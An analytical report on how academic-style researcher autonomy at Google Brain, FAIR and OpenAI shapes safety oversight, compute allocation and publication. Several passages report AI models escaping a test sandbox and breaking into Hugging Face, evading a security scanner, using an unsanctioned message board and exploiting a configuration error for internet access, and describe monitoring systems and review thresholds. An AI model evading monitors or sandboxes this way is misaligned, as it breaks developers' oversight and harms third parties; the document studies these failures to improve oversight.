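# Academic research culture in industrial AI labs and its effect on safety oversight

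## What researcher autonomy and safety oversight mean at an AI company

In the 2010s, Google Brain, Facebook's FAIR lab and the early OpenAI attracted academics by letting them publish and choose their own projects. Today the leading AI labs sell products, and their researchers work with models that can write code, use the internet and break into computer systems. Only part of the earlier academic freedom has survived. It affects how well a company can catch dangerous work, though it isn't obvious whether it helps or hurts.

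A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, needs safety oversight, which means that someone other than the person doing the work can review it, monitor it and, if necessary, stop it. A scientist trained in a university expects to follow a problem without asking anyone. These expectations do conflict, but less than they seem to, because "autonomy" covers several freedoms and only some of them interfere with oversight.

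### The parts of autonomy

Researcher autonomy is a researcher's power to choose problems, methods and collaborators without prior approval. That power is of little use to someone who has no computers to run the chosen experiment or can't tell anyone the result. So in practice autonomy has four parts: choice of problem, control of resources, publication freedom, and freedom to speak and work with outsiders. Publication freedom means that an employee can publish results without the employer vetoing, delaying or editing them for business reasons. A lab that publishes papers six months late, after lawyers have cut parts of them, doesn't meet this standard.

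A lab can give researchers money, control over their direction or freedom to publish without giving them all three. Work (2016), in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, interviewed twelve machine learning researchers in universities and companies and found several examples. One had worked for a company with "tremendous resources" but had to ask for everything, even a computer, though the boss generally agreed. As a professor, the same person had far less money but decided alone how to spend it. The company eventually laid off the whole research group, which had at first been well shielded from its finances. A few industry researchers said that a corporate setting could delay a paper but not prohibit it. Another interviewee left for a university after the employer turned towards outside clients and the lab's research became more short-term. One researcher found that industry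 steered the work less than academia had, because a professor always needs the next paper to win the next grant. The interviewees recommended one another, and there were only twelve of them, so the study can't show how common any of these experiences is.

*Managing autonomy in university–industry research* (Zalewska-Kurek and Harms, 2019) draws on interviews with 14 management scholars in the Netherlands who ran joint doctoral projects with companies. It distinguishes scientific autonomy, the say over a project's direction and how to carry out the research, from operational autonomy, which covers the working conditions around it. The scholars were willing to give up operational autonomy in order to collaborate, but they held on firmly to scientific autonomy. If AI researchers feel the same way, they should be able to tolerate a good deal of safety oversight, because most of it concerns where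 code runs, who logs it and who signs off. A months-long delay to a large experiment would be harder to accept. The comparison may not hold, though, because a professor with a university post can leave a sponsor more easily than an employee can leave an employer.

Freedom to speak to outsiders depends partly on law. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared recent AI statutes and found that California's SB 53 protects certain employees who blow the whistle, while New York's RAISE Act contains no such protection. Companies can also create their own channels. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it was placing four external evaluators (organisations outside the company that test its models or investigate its incidents) inside the company, under protocols that include discussions with employees. Such a channel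 is worth having, but the company sets its terms, whereas a university scientist can talk to colleagues elsewhere without a protocol.

### What academics get in exchange for being checked

University scientists have always been subject to checks. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) described four norms that scientists hold each other to. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism", in Merton's non-political sense, means that findings belong to the scientific community and should not be kept secret. Disinterestedness comes from institutional control and doesn't require scientists to be unselfish. Organised scepticism means suspending judgement and testing beliefs against evidence and logic.

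Credit connects the norms. A scientist gives up ownership of a discovery in return for recognition, which depends on publication. Henry Cavendish was admired for his talent but drew some disapproval for keeping important discoveries to himself. Merton used the same system to explain why fraud seemed so rare in science. He credited the "rigorous policing" of results by fellow experts, since he saw no good evidence that scientists were unusually honest.

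Relying on peers to police research has two problems at an AI company. First, peers judge whether a result is true, and a referee can reject a paper about a reckless experiment only after the experiment has run. Second, this policing depends on publication. If a company lets scientists pick their projects but keeps the results secret, they have academic freedom without the peer scrutiny that used to accompany it.

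Industrial researchers still profess the older norms. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, quotes a May 2024 post by Yann LeCun, FAIR's founding director, which says that research only counts as science once others can reproduce it and reviewers have checked a published account. Houssard then compared how academic and industrial authors handle papers and the accompanying software, and found large differences. Academics use code mainly to get papers published, while in industry the code itself brings credibility and money. An industrial researcher can therefore build a reputation with less help from outside referees, which gives those referees a little less influence even where the company allows publication.

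### From first experiment to release

Safety oversight has to happen at particular points in a model's development and release. In November 2026, OpenAI set out three successive stages in *Managing frontier AI risk*: research, use by employees, and release to outside users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. The research stage includes two quite different activities, and a reviewer has different options for each.

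Exploratory experiments come first, including small training runs, trials of new methods and tests of half-finished models. Bottom-up projects, which researchers start themselves, usually begin here. There is no product to inspect yet, and the model may be less safe than any that customers will use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. A reviewer can still check whether the code runs in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), whether the sandbox has any path to the internet, and whether anything is monitoring the experiment.

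OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that, until the summer of 2026, the company's monitoring concentrated on employees' use of frontier models and on the largest training runs, and did not cover every research job in which a model used tools. Under the new system, automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful investigating systems. The highest-priority alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Because research teams are included, people close to an experiment may help to judge it. The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches, enough for researchers short of computing power to notice.

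A large training run is easier to oversee, if only because it ties up so much hardware that nobody can start one without management's agreement. A reviewer can examine what the model has learned so far, check whether it is cheating on its training tasks, and refuse to let the run begin or continue. OpenAI used that power in 2026, when it halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no frontier run of this type should continue without structured safety documentation. The ideal is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, but the company admits that it is still some way from that.

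Written policies gave reviewers less power over a model's development than over its release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an organisation that tests models, found commitments to run evaluations during training and to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before safeguards are ready. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company could not release a model with "High" dangerous capability to customers until it had dealt with the risk. It promised safeguards sufficient to minimise risks during development, whatever its release plans, only for models at the next level, "Critical".

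Next, employees start to use the model for real work. Kwon and Casper call this internal deployment and list how it differs from serving customers. Staff may have "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. The model may read the company's private code, change some of it and launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) concluded that governance of this stage appeared to be absent. The research tradition makes this gap harder to close, because a model that helps with experiments is doing research and running the company's operations at the same time. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems that companies build and use solely for scientific research and development, but Kwon and Casper point out that the line between exempt research and regulated use can be unclear.

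Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest that a reviewer ask how long the models work without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, who has access, which uses the company forbids, and whether anyone has deliberately tried to get a model past its monitors. A reviewer can also withdraw staff access to the model. OpenAI did so in July 2026, after a model built for long tasks got around a security scanner and stated in its reasoning that it was doing so.

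Reviewers have the most evidence at release, the last stage. A release gate is a safety decision that a model must pass before customers get it, and it can draw on alerts from internal use and tests by outside parties. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. Released models also run under production controls, which are the monitoring, access limits and safeguards on what customers use, and users, journalists and rival firms start finding faults. An internal research model, which the company uses but doesn't release, never reaches this gate, and people outside the company don't get the chance to report its faults.

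### Does autonomy hide problems or expose them?

There are two opposed hypotheses about how autonomy affects this sequence. One is that it lets work escape review, because researchers who can start and run projects without approval will do so in the early stages, where there are fewest checks, and will see reviewers as obstacles to science. The other is that autonomous researchers provide the review themselves, because they understand the models better than their managers do, care about their standing with other scientists, and will expose problems that a manager with a launch date would rather ignore.

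Both hypotheses could be true of the same company, because they depend on different parts of autonomy. To escape review, researchers need to choose their own research problems and control resources, whereas exposing a safety problem requires freedom to publish and to speak to outsiders. The worst arrangement for safety would then be a lab that lets its scientists launch experiments freely but forbids them to discuss the results. A lab that controls experiments strictly but speech only loosely would give a reviewer most of what is needed under both hypotheses.

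An incident in July 2026 offers some support to each side. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got out of their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards for the tests, and according to its technical report, its production guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That looks like research escaping review. But *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) notes that an internal team had seen an agent using an unsanctioned message board as early as late May. The company still missed its chances to act, which suggests that researchers who can see a problem are of limited use if they have no way to make anyone respond to it.

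### Three possible causes of weak safety processes

Academic autonomy is only one possible explanation when a safety process fails. If it is the cause, failures should be more common in researcher-run work that is exempt from review than in products or in projects that management assigns.

Commercial pressure would produce a different pattern of safety failures. Managers who want to match a competitor or meet a deadline shorten tests, approve a model without proper review, or promise to add a safeguard later. Failures should then cluster near launches and be less common in research that isn't tied to a product.

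The remaining possible explanation is the start-up habit of fixing faults after they appear. OpenAI has a principled version of this, which it calls iterative deployment. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the company's reasoning that the way to make the next system safe is "to learn from the current system". This approach has some merit, since nobody can foresee every fault, and OpenAI did turn its July failures into new tests. But each repair follows a failure, and failures do more harm as models grow more capable. If this habit is to blame, similar failures should recur in both research and products, because the same people bring the same attitude to both.

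These predictions are hard to test. Released products draw public complaints that internal systems don't, so a simple count of known failures will exaggerate the role of launches. The causes can also combine, for example when researchers test a model under weak controls because its release date is close.

A failure in research also doesn't automatically count against academic autonomy. OpenAI disabled the safeguards in July so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities, and described the exercise as routine testing. That was a decision about measurement, which the company could have made without any scientist insisting on being left alone. To blame autonomy, one would have to show that researchers obtained the exemption for themselves or that reviewers deferred to them. Without such evidence, the company may just have decided that monitoring research wasn't worthwhile.

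In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's monitors caught another research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. EconoTimes reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A repeat so soon fits the habit of fixing faults one at a time. But both incidents happened in research, and for the start-up explanation to hold, similar failures would also have to occur in the products.

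## How Google Brain, FAIR and OpenAI recruited academics

AI companies first offered researchers autonomy to recruit them from universities. University scientists had made critical early breakthroughs in machine learning, and in the mid-2010s American technology firms hired many of them but let them keep publishing, as Hemmadi recounts in *Publish or profit* (2024). The firms could easily offer better salaries and computers than universities. It was harder to convince academics that they would keep the considerable freedom they already had, and Google, Facebook and OpenAI tried to do this in different ways.

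### Google: from product research to Brain

The jobs Google first offered academics were not very academic. Spector, Norvig and Petrov (2012), who worked at Google, described in *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* how the company blurred the line between research and engineering. It wanted research to benefit users "within a few years at most". Teams usually wrote production or near-production code from the first day, and the same team typically explored an idea, built the software and helped to run the service. Welsh (2012), in a blog post with the same title, took the paper's main point to be that most research at Google happened in the daily work of building products.

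Product teams at Google often ran into problems that nobody had solved at the company's scale, and their solutions counted as research. MapReduce and BigTable, two of Google's systems for handling huge amounts of data, began this way. Google also had a separate research group, but it too ran large services, including Google Translate. Projects could move between engineering and research teams. YouTube's recommendation system, for example, began in several engineering groups and later moved to a research team.

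A scientist who accepted this arrangement got computing power, real data and a great many users to experiment on. Google also encouraged publication, and its output rose from 13 papers in 2003 to 279 in 2011, although critics complained that it published too little. The offer was weaker on choice of project, because Google tried to split long-term research into shorter pieces with measurable results, each of which might have commercial value. Spector and colleagues admitted that this probably favoured incremental work and could fail if progress required big leaps in different directions. They used "risk" to mean that a project might fail or that a new technology might catch Google unprepared, and didn't discuss whether an experiment could do harm.

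Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, offered researchers much more freedom than was usual at the company. Brian Lee, who worked at Brain on machine learning for smell, describes the difference in *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), an essay on the blog Modern Descartes. Machine learning experts could always earn a lot at Google, but they usually had to work on advertising, search ranking or recommendations. Brain and its rivals employed hundreds of people to do pure research instead, at pay that Lee estimates was roughly ten times academia's. The culture was "freewheeling" and bottom-up. For some time, Google even linked researchers' promotions to outside recognition of their work, which gave other scientists an indirect say in its employees' careers.

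Besides hiring established academics, Brain ran a one-year residency from 2016 for people who wanted to learn deep-learning research. Lee, who was self-taught, needed about two years to blend in. Lee's account isn't neutral, since Google had laid Lee off a few months before the essay appeared, but Lee had written the original version while still employed there.

The two models also differ in how easily a safety reviewer could have found the work. Under the older model, research code soon became product code and would have been subject to whatever checks Google applied to its products. An open-ended project at Brain could run for years without becoming part of a product or undergoing those checks.

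### LeCun's terms at Facebook

Facebook shaped its offer around Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer at New York University. According to LeCun's interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Facebook called him and Yoshua Bengio, another leading figure in the field, for advice, and then asked whether LeCun would join. He was happy at NYU, didn't want to leave New York, and was working on subjects such as robotics and computational neuroscience that didn't suit a company, so he gave Facebook a list of other people to talk to. When Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, contacted him about creating a research lab, LeCun again refused to leave the university or the city, and Facebook eventually accepted both conditions.

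LeCun stayed at NYU as a part-time professor and kept teaching. He also kept his students and postdocs, but gave up the directorship of the university's data science centre. The new lab, which became known as FAIR (Facebook AI Research), would have offices just up the street. LeCun planned to do research at NYU that focused more on principles and less on applications, and to lead projects at Facebook that were better suited to industry. Being in New York also helped with recruitment, because the city had people with industrial research experience, and some Europeans would move there but not to California.

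Facebook also had data to offer. *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)* (2013) said the partnership aimed to harness the social network's "massive trove of data". *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013) reprinted LeCun's announcement, which stressed the lab's long-term goal of bringing about major advances in AI and ended by saying that the lab was hiring.

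The interview doesn't mention a right to publish. LeCun had a different protection, because a professor who still has a lab and students can leave if the company breaks its word. Someone who resigned from a university to join FAIR had no such fallback. LeCun's arrangement wasn't unusual. Two of the twelve researchers Work interviewed in 2016 were on loan to industry from universities, and another thought that double posts might keep universities from losing their staff altogether.

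Companies influenced researchers' choice of subject even when the researchers kept a university post. Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, identified 3,965 AI researchers with posts in both sectors and compared the papers each wrote with university colleagues and with company colleagues. On average, the company papers got between 12% and 44% more citations, depending on the method, and the gain was larger at firms with more resources. They were also more likely to be about topics that firms cared about, such as language processing, and less likely to deal with medicine, biochemistry or physics. If a company hires a team with a shared interest and gives it data on that subject, the team will probably choose to study it without being told to.

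### OpenAI's promise to publish

OpenAI launched in December 2015 with backing from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other technology entrepreneurs. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) noted that its staff included Ilya Sutskever, a prominent deep-learning researcher from Google, and that it was announced during Neural Information Processing Systems, the field's biggest conference. Whatever the reason for the timing, the conference was a good place to reach potential recruits. By the following summer, Work's interviewees regarded such conferences as places where companies recruited.

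OpenAI, a new non-profit without Google's products or Facebook's users, could offer academics a purpose and a promise of openness. Its founding announcement, preserved in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced*, described an institution that would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders and would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code. An early mission statement, written when OpenAI had 60 researchers and engineers, committed it to long-term research and said that it published at the leading conferences. The statement also described the staff as dedicated to the mission regardless of "opportunities for selfish gain".

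OpenAI encouraged its researchers to publish, which is weaker than giving them a right to publish, and it soon qualified that encouragement. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research at the time, but that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Publication freedom rules out interference for business reasons, so limits based on safety and security are strictly compatible with it. But a researcher whose paper the company has blocked may not be able to tell whether the reason was security or business, especially once OpenAI was selling products and had commercial grounds for secrecy too.

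### Why a company pays for research it gives away

Recruitment is the best-supported explanation. Work's interviewees understood that companies let people publish in order to attract others, and one said the employer paid researchers an incentive to publish. Critics took Apple's silence as a sign that its machine learning wasn't very advanced. Lee hadn't considered applying there, and argues that a company that needs several thousand machine learning engineers can reasonably pay for a handful of top scientists to attract them. An executive at ServiceNow, a business software firm with a 55-person AI research group, told Hemmadi that the group helps convince customers as well as recruits that the firm is serious about AI.

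A company also needs people who can understand what others have discovered. Spector and colleagues valued publication partly because it brought feedback and collaborations, and they hoped that contact with universities would keep researchers from becoming too absorbed in products to notice new developments. Lee compares this arrangement to a retainer fee, because the experts follow their own interests in good times and the company drafts them for urgent work when a competitor surprises it. Lee points out that this plan can fail because the experts may resign when the company cancels their favourite projects.

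Some open research pays for itself. Better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training) let Google reach the same performance with less computing. Distillation, which transfers what a large model has learned to a smaller one, makes models cheaper to run. Geoffrey Hinton took leave from the University of Toronto to join Google, and in 2015 he and collaborators there published an influential paper on distillation. Yue treats it as a case where company and scientist wanted the same thing. Google could use efficient models in mobile applications, Hinton was continuing his earlier academic research, and Google had the data and computers to show that the method worked at scale.

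It's harder to explain why Google gave away the transformer, the model design behind modern chatbots. Under Lee's "catalyst theory", Google gained from almost any progress in the field, including progress by outsiders, because it was one of the few companies that could bring a new language technology to a billion people. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about large technology firms, which can recover some of the benefits of what they give away by hiring people who learned on their free tools and by buying start-ups. But the catalyst theory depends on having no rival that can exploit the same discoveries equally well, and Lee thought it was "almost certainly dead at Google" once OpenAI had allied itself with Microsoft. A less strategic reason for openness was that researchers could quit and take their knowledge with them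 anyway.

These are all reasons for a company to allow publication while it is profitable, but they don't give employees a right to keep publishing once it isn't.

If scientists value publishing enough, an employer that allows it should be able to pay them less. The economist Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by finding scientists who had received several job offers and comparing each person's offers with one another. Comparing salaries between open and secretive firms would have been misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom.

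Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, gives the wage equation behind the study. In slightly simplified notation it is:

w = γb + γ(φs − a)S

Here w is the wage, γ is the researcher's ability, and b is the basic value of a researcher's work to the firm. S is 1 if the firm takes part in open science and 0 if it doesn't. Open science may make the researcher more productive, for example by giving the firm earlier access to other people's discoveries. The value of this added productivity is s, and the researcher receives a fraction φ of it. The pay that the researcher would give up to do open science is a. Firms that take part in open science pay less whenever a is greater than φs.

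Suppose that b is $100,000, s is $20,000, researchers receive half of the extra value, and a is $35,000. A researcher with an ability of 1 is offered $100,000 by a secretive firm and $75,000 by an open one. A researcher with an ability of 2 is offered $200,000 and $150,000. If the abler researcher takes the open job and the other takes the secretive one, a survey will show the open firm paying $50,000 more, even though each researcher's open offer was 25% lower. Stern's data showed a similar pattern. In a simple comparison, open firms appeared to pay more, and the discount appeared only after Stern controlled for differences between individuals.

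The main sample was 66 biologists who were finishing a first postdoctoral job and had 164 job offers between them. Stern recorded each offer's salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the scientist could continue existing research projects, which is a limited form of project choice. Stern's 1999 working paper put the salary discount at about 25%, and the negative relationship in the published version held when Stern excluded academic jobs.

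Job offers are better evidence than opinions, because an employer has to be willing to honour them. Still, 66 biologists is a small sample, and the method assumes that open employers don't differ from secretive ones in some other way that affects pay. Williams also notes that the biologists may have been thinking of their careers. A scientist who accepts lower pay now because publications will lead to a better job later might care very little about openness itself.

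In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would require from firms with different publishing policies. The answers varied widely. Many scientists cared little about publishing and some regarded it as a burden, but abler scientists tended to want more money to give it up. A company could therefore staff a secretive lab quite cheaply, but would probably lose some of the best candidates. The jobs were hypothetical, though, so respondents may have overstated the salaries they would require.

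### Did AI researchers pay for their freedom?

Stern's result implies that the same person will get a lower offer from an open company than from a comparable secretive one. The people who joined Brain got both freedom and far more money than a university would have paid, which doesn't contradict Stern because his result doesn't imply that an open company will pay less than a university. Testing his result in AI would require researchers with offers from both open and comparable secretive companies.

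The New York Times reported in 2018 that the non-profit OpenAI had paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to tax filings, and that he had turned down offers several times as large. He appears to have accepted less money to work at OpenAI. The freedom to publish can't by itself explain this, because Google also published a great deal. He may have been drawn by OpenAI's mission or by the chance to influence a new organisation.

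Stern's equation also allows for high pay at open labs. If open science makes a researcher much more productive and scarce experts can claim most of the gain, φs may be as large as a, which would eliminate the discount. High AI salaries are therefore consistent with the theory but only weak evidence for it.

In a model by the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, which Williams also explains, scientists accept lower pay in exchange for choosing their own projects. Universities give them that choice and pay them R, the wage they could earn outside science. A company can assign them to the most profitable line of work, so it has to pay R + (1 − q)z, where q is the chance that they would have chosen that line anyway and z is the extra pay they need to work on something they wouldn't have chosen. If R is $100,000, q is 60% and z is $50,000, the company pays $120,000. The higher wage is worth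 paying when a valuable product is near, but in the early stages, when success is distant and uncertain, it's cheaper to let scientists choose their own work.

In the model, the more valuable the final product, the earlier it makes sense for companies to take over research from universities. If the same logic holds inside a company, a lab's researchers should lose freedom once their models become very valuable, and something like this did later happen to their choice of projects. The model also points to a weakness in what Brain, FAIR and OpenAI offered. Universities in the model commit in advance to leaving scientists in control, but a company's owners can make the same promise and go back on it when a profitable opportunity comes up.

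### How many researchers moved, and why

New graduates were already choosing industry when the labs began hiring. *The Future of Computing Research* (Boules, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) found that over three years, twice as many new computing PhDs had gone to industry as to academia, and that roughly half of those in industry took research jobs. Companies also hired professors and sometimes entire research groups. Google published heavily and still hired academics in large numbers, although Boules and colleagues had suggested that corporate labs with an open publishing style might reduce the pressure to do so, since ideas could reach companies without people moving.

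Jurowetzki and colleagues followed 60,701 AI researchers through the affiliations on their papers between 2000 and 2020. About 89% stayed in academia, 3% were in industry throughout, and 8% moved between the two. The losses were concentrated at top institutions. Of all the moves researchers made from the five highest-ranked institutions, 25% were into industry. People who worked on deep learning or had many citations were more likely to go, and they tended to go early in their careers. Google was the main destination, and moves to Facebook grew quickly after 2015. A smaller number of researchers moved back to universities.

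These figures probably understate the movement. Jurowetzki and colleagues included only people whose publications they could observe over at least five years, so they would not have counted a student who went straight to a company and stopped publishing. They also found that researchers' citations rose after the move but that the gain faded the longer they stayed in industry. Yue's more favourable result concerns people who kept writing with a university team, and that connection may partly explain the difference.

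When Work asked researchers why they had chosen industry or academia, they mostly talked about freedom and choice. In industry they no longer had to chase grants, and they could use datasets and computers that no university could provide. Many said the move hadn't fundamentally changed their research. A few suspected that the hierarchy at a large lab such as Google DeepMind would restrict them, and preferred start-ups. Almost none worried about a brain drain. Most expected a cycle in which companies would lose interest in machine learning and many researchers would return to universities.

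AI researchers had not returned to academia in large numbers by the early 2020s. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 reports that 70.7% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took industry jobs in 2022, while 20% went into academia. In 2011, the two shares were almost equal, at about 41% each.

The evidence for 2026 is more anecdotal. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier (2026) describe friends and colleagues leaving prestigious institutions, including their own, Stanford and the University of Texas. The attraction has changed somewhat since LeCun's day. Lab employees can use models months before the public has anything comparable, and the median OpenAI researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for each day of human labour. Publication is now a smaller part of the offer, although OpenAI's *Hello World* introduced a blog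 where researchers can post early ideas, much as in a lab notebook.

Chandar and Frazier fear that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. They chose to stay outside the labs, so they have an obvious interest in thinking that choice matters, but their concern is reasonable. LeCun's terms let him direct Facebook's lab while still teaching at NYU. When an academic leaves a university altogether, the students who might one day regulate or test these companies have one fewer person to learn from.

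## Who chooses the projects and allots the computers

How much researchers benefit from the freedom to choose a problem depends on compute allocation, which is how a lab divides its computing capacity among projects. At an AI company, that capacity is mostly accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. Google Brain let its researchers decide most of the allocation among themselves. At Google and OpenAI, executives now make the biggest allocation decisions, mainly because a large model needs far more chips than any one person's share.

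### From proposal to experiment

Google Brain gave each researcher credits to spend on chips in an internal market where prices changed with demand, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Researchers wrote their code, checked the price and bought time for a run. If the run cost too much, they could wait or ask colleagues for help. Anna Goldie, who worked there, recalled researchers pooling credits and using those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Supervision was minimal, so a researcher could finish a small experiment before any manager had evaluated it.

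OpenAI's procedure is much more centralised. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that every one to two months he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. The ranking guides how they share out the chips. A researcher with a new idea has to persuade someone before running a large experiment, and may lose the chips at the next review if the priorities change.

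By June 2026, OpenAI had become more directive. Chen said in Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026) that the company was giving large blocks of computing power to a small number of projects, perhaps three to five from each part of the research organisation. Managers also got pools of computing power to hand out as they liked. A small proposal may therefore need only a manager's agreement, while a large one has to become part of the company's main plan.

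Both companies have used the word "credits", but with different meanings. At Brain, researchers were entitled to credits that they could spend on their own ideas. At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for them, according to a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*.

A central list of projects should help safety reviewers by showing them what work is under way. But if Chen and Pachocki spent an hour on each of 300 projects, a single review would take them seven and a half working weeks, nearly the whole interval between reviews. For most projects they presumably rely on what managers tell them, and a safety reviewer would have to do the same. A ranking by scientific promise also doesn't identify which experiments could do harm. And Chen told Core Memory that researchers try to make "backroom deals" for chips, so the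 spreadsheet may be wrong about where some of the chips are.

### A worked example

Take an invented lab with 1,000 accelerators and 200 researchers. An equal share is 5 accelerators each. One researcher wants to train a model that needs 500 accelerators for 30 days:

500 accelerators × 30 days × 24 hours = 360,000 accelerator-hours

Five accelerators supply 120 accelerator-hours a day, so the researcher working alone would need 3,000 days, or more than eight years. Finishing in a month would require the shares of 100 people, half the lab.

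Brain actually had this problem. David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI before co-leading Brain, recalled in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* that anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to convince 19 or 20 colleagues not to do any work. In the invented lab, 20 shares would provide 100 accelerators, and the run would still take 150 days, during which the colleagues would put off their own papers for somebody else's.

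If a manager controls the chips, one decision can start the run, which makes that decision a convenient point for safety oversight. The lab can require a reviewer's approval before it releases the 500 accelerators, and the reviewer has only one project to study.

If 100 researchers instead keep their shares and each run a separate experiment on 5 accelerators for the same 30 days, they also use 360,000 accelerator-hours in total, but each experiment uses only 3,600. A lab that reviews every job above 50,000 accelerator-hours would review the single large run and none of the small ones.

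A size threshold is also easy to get around. Researchers can save a partly trained model and resume later, so they could split the large run into eight consecutive jobs of 45,000 accelerator-hours, each below the threshold. The lab can close this loophole by applying the threshold to the total computing that has gone into a model across all jobs.

The threshold is harder to set for experiments on models the lab has already trained. Giving a capable model new tools, or testing whether it can break into a computer, may take few chips. The danger depends on what the model can do and which systems it can reach, and reviewers can't judge either from the size of the job. A rule that applies to particular models works better. In August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required staff to run it in more secure research environments.

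Labs centralised their chips for reasons other than safety, and whether this makes large training runs safer depends on who approves them. An executive who has built the company's research plan around a run is unlikely to be impartial about whether it should start.

### Why Google gave up the credit market

Luan says that from about 2012 to 2017, a researcher and a few friends could write a paper that changed the field. After that, progress came increasingly from scale, and he thinks most labs were slow to notice. When he joined OpenAI, its technical identity wasn't very distinct from Google Brain's. He spent much of his time moving the lab from bottom-up research towards a few large scientific goals, while leaving researchers some room to choose their own work.

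This also meant caring less about what academics reward. Luan, who helped write the paper on GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models, remembers how short the section describing the model was, because the design was standard and the work was in the data and the scale. He and his co-author expected the field's veterans to hate the paper for its lack of novelty.

Google had invented the underlying technology, and its researcher Noam Shazeer was already talking about models with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). While OpenAI was training GPT-3, Luan woke up every day worrying that Shazeer would get there first. He told Latent Space that Google would have destroyed OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half of its chips. After Luan moved to Google, he concluded that the credit market had made it almost impossible to assemble that many chips.

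Luan was explaining his own side's victory, and he credited it to the focus he had promoted. But he had worked at both companies, and Jeff Dean, who oversaw Brain, partly agrees with him. Dean told Latent Space in February 2026 that he had written a one-page memo calling Google "stupid" for fragmenting its resources. Brain and other parts of Google Research had separate projects on language models and on models that handle images as well as text. DeepMind, the London lab that Google also owned, had its own projects of both kinds. Dean wanted to combine them all into one, which became Gemini.

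Luan blamed a market that divided chips among individuals, whereas Dean complained that whole groups were duplicating each other's work and dividing up the best people too. Abolishing Brain's credits would not have solved the problem Dean described, because DeepMind would still have been training rival models.

In April 2023, Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the new lab "one focused team" in the announcement, and Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as the company's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. The two labs had very different habits. *Google*, from the newsletter 94040, quotes a former senior engineer who told WIRED that Jeff Dean at Brain "let people do their thing", while DeepMind "felt like an army".

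Google continued to centralise after the merger. In 2024 it moved the remaining model-building teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind, concentrating the work that used the most computing power, according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai listed "smarter compute allocation" as one benefit of the previous year's changes. In August 2026, as Dean was leaving after 27 years, Google announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that one executive, Koray Kavukcuoglu, would lead Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app. Researchers who disagree with the product's priorities now work under the same executive as the people who build it.

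### What Google's researchers can still choose

Google still has a pool of computing power for individual researchers, but Andrew Dai, who worked in its AI lab until recently, told Bloomberg that the pool shrinks when the company is training large models. Researchers who want more computing power tend to pick short-term questions whose answers might improve the next version of Gemini. In 2024, one large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some researchers abandoned their work.

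Dai noticed that Gemini couldn't tell from photographs who was winning a board game, and he thought this weakness in visual reasoning was worth studying. Google hadn't forbidden the project, but he concluded that he would never get enough chips for it there and left to found a company. Tom McGrath, another former researcher, describes the choice as a carrot and a stick. Researchers who join the main language-model effort get computing power and better chances of promotion, while those who don't may have no chips at all.

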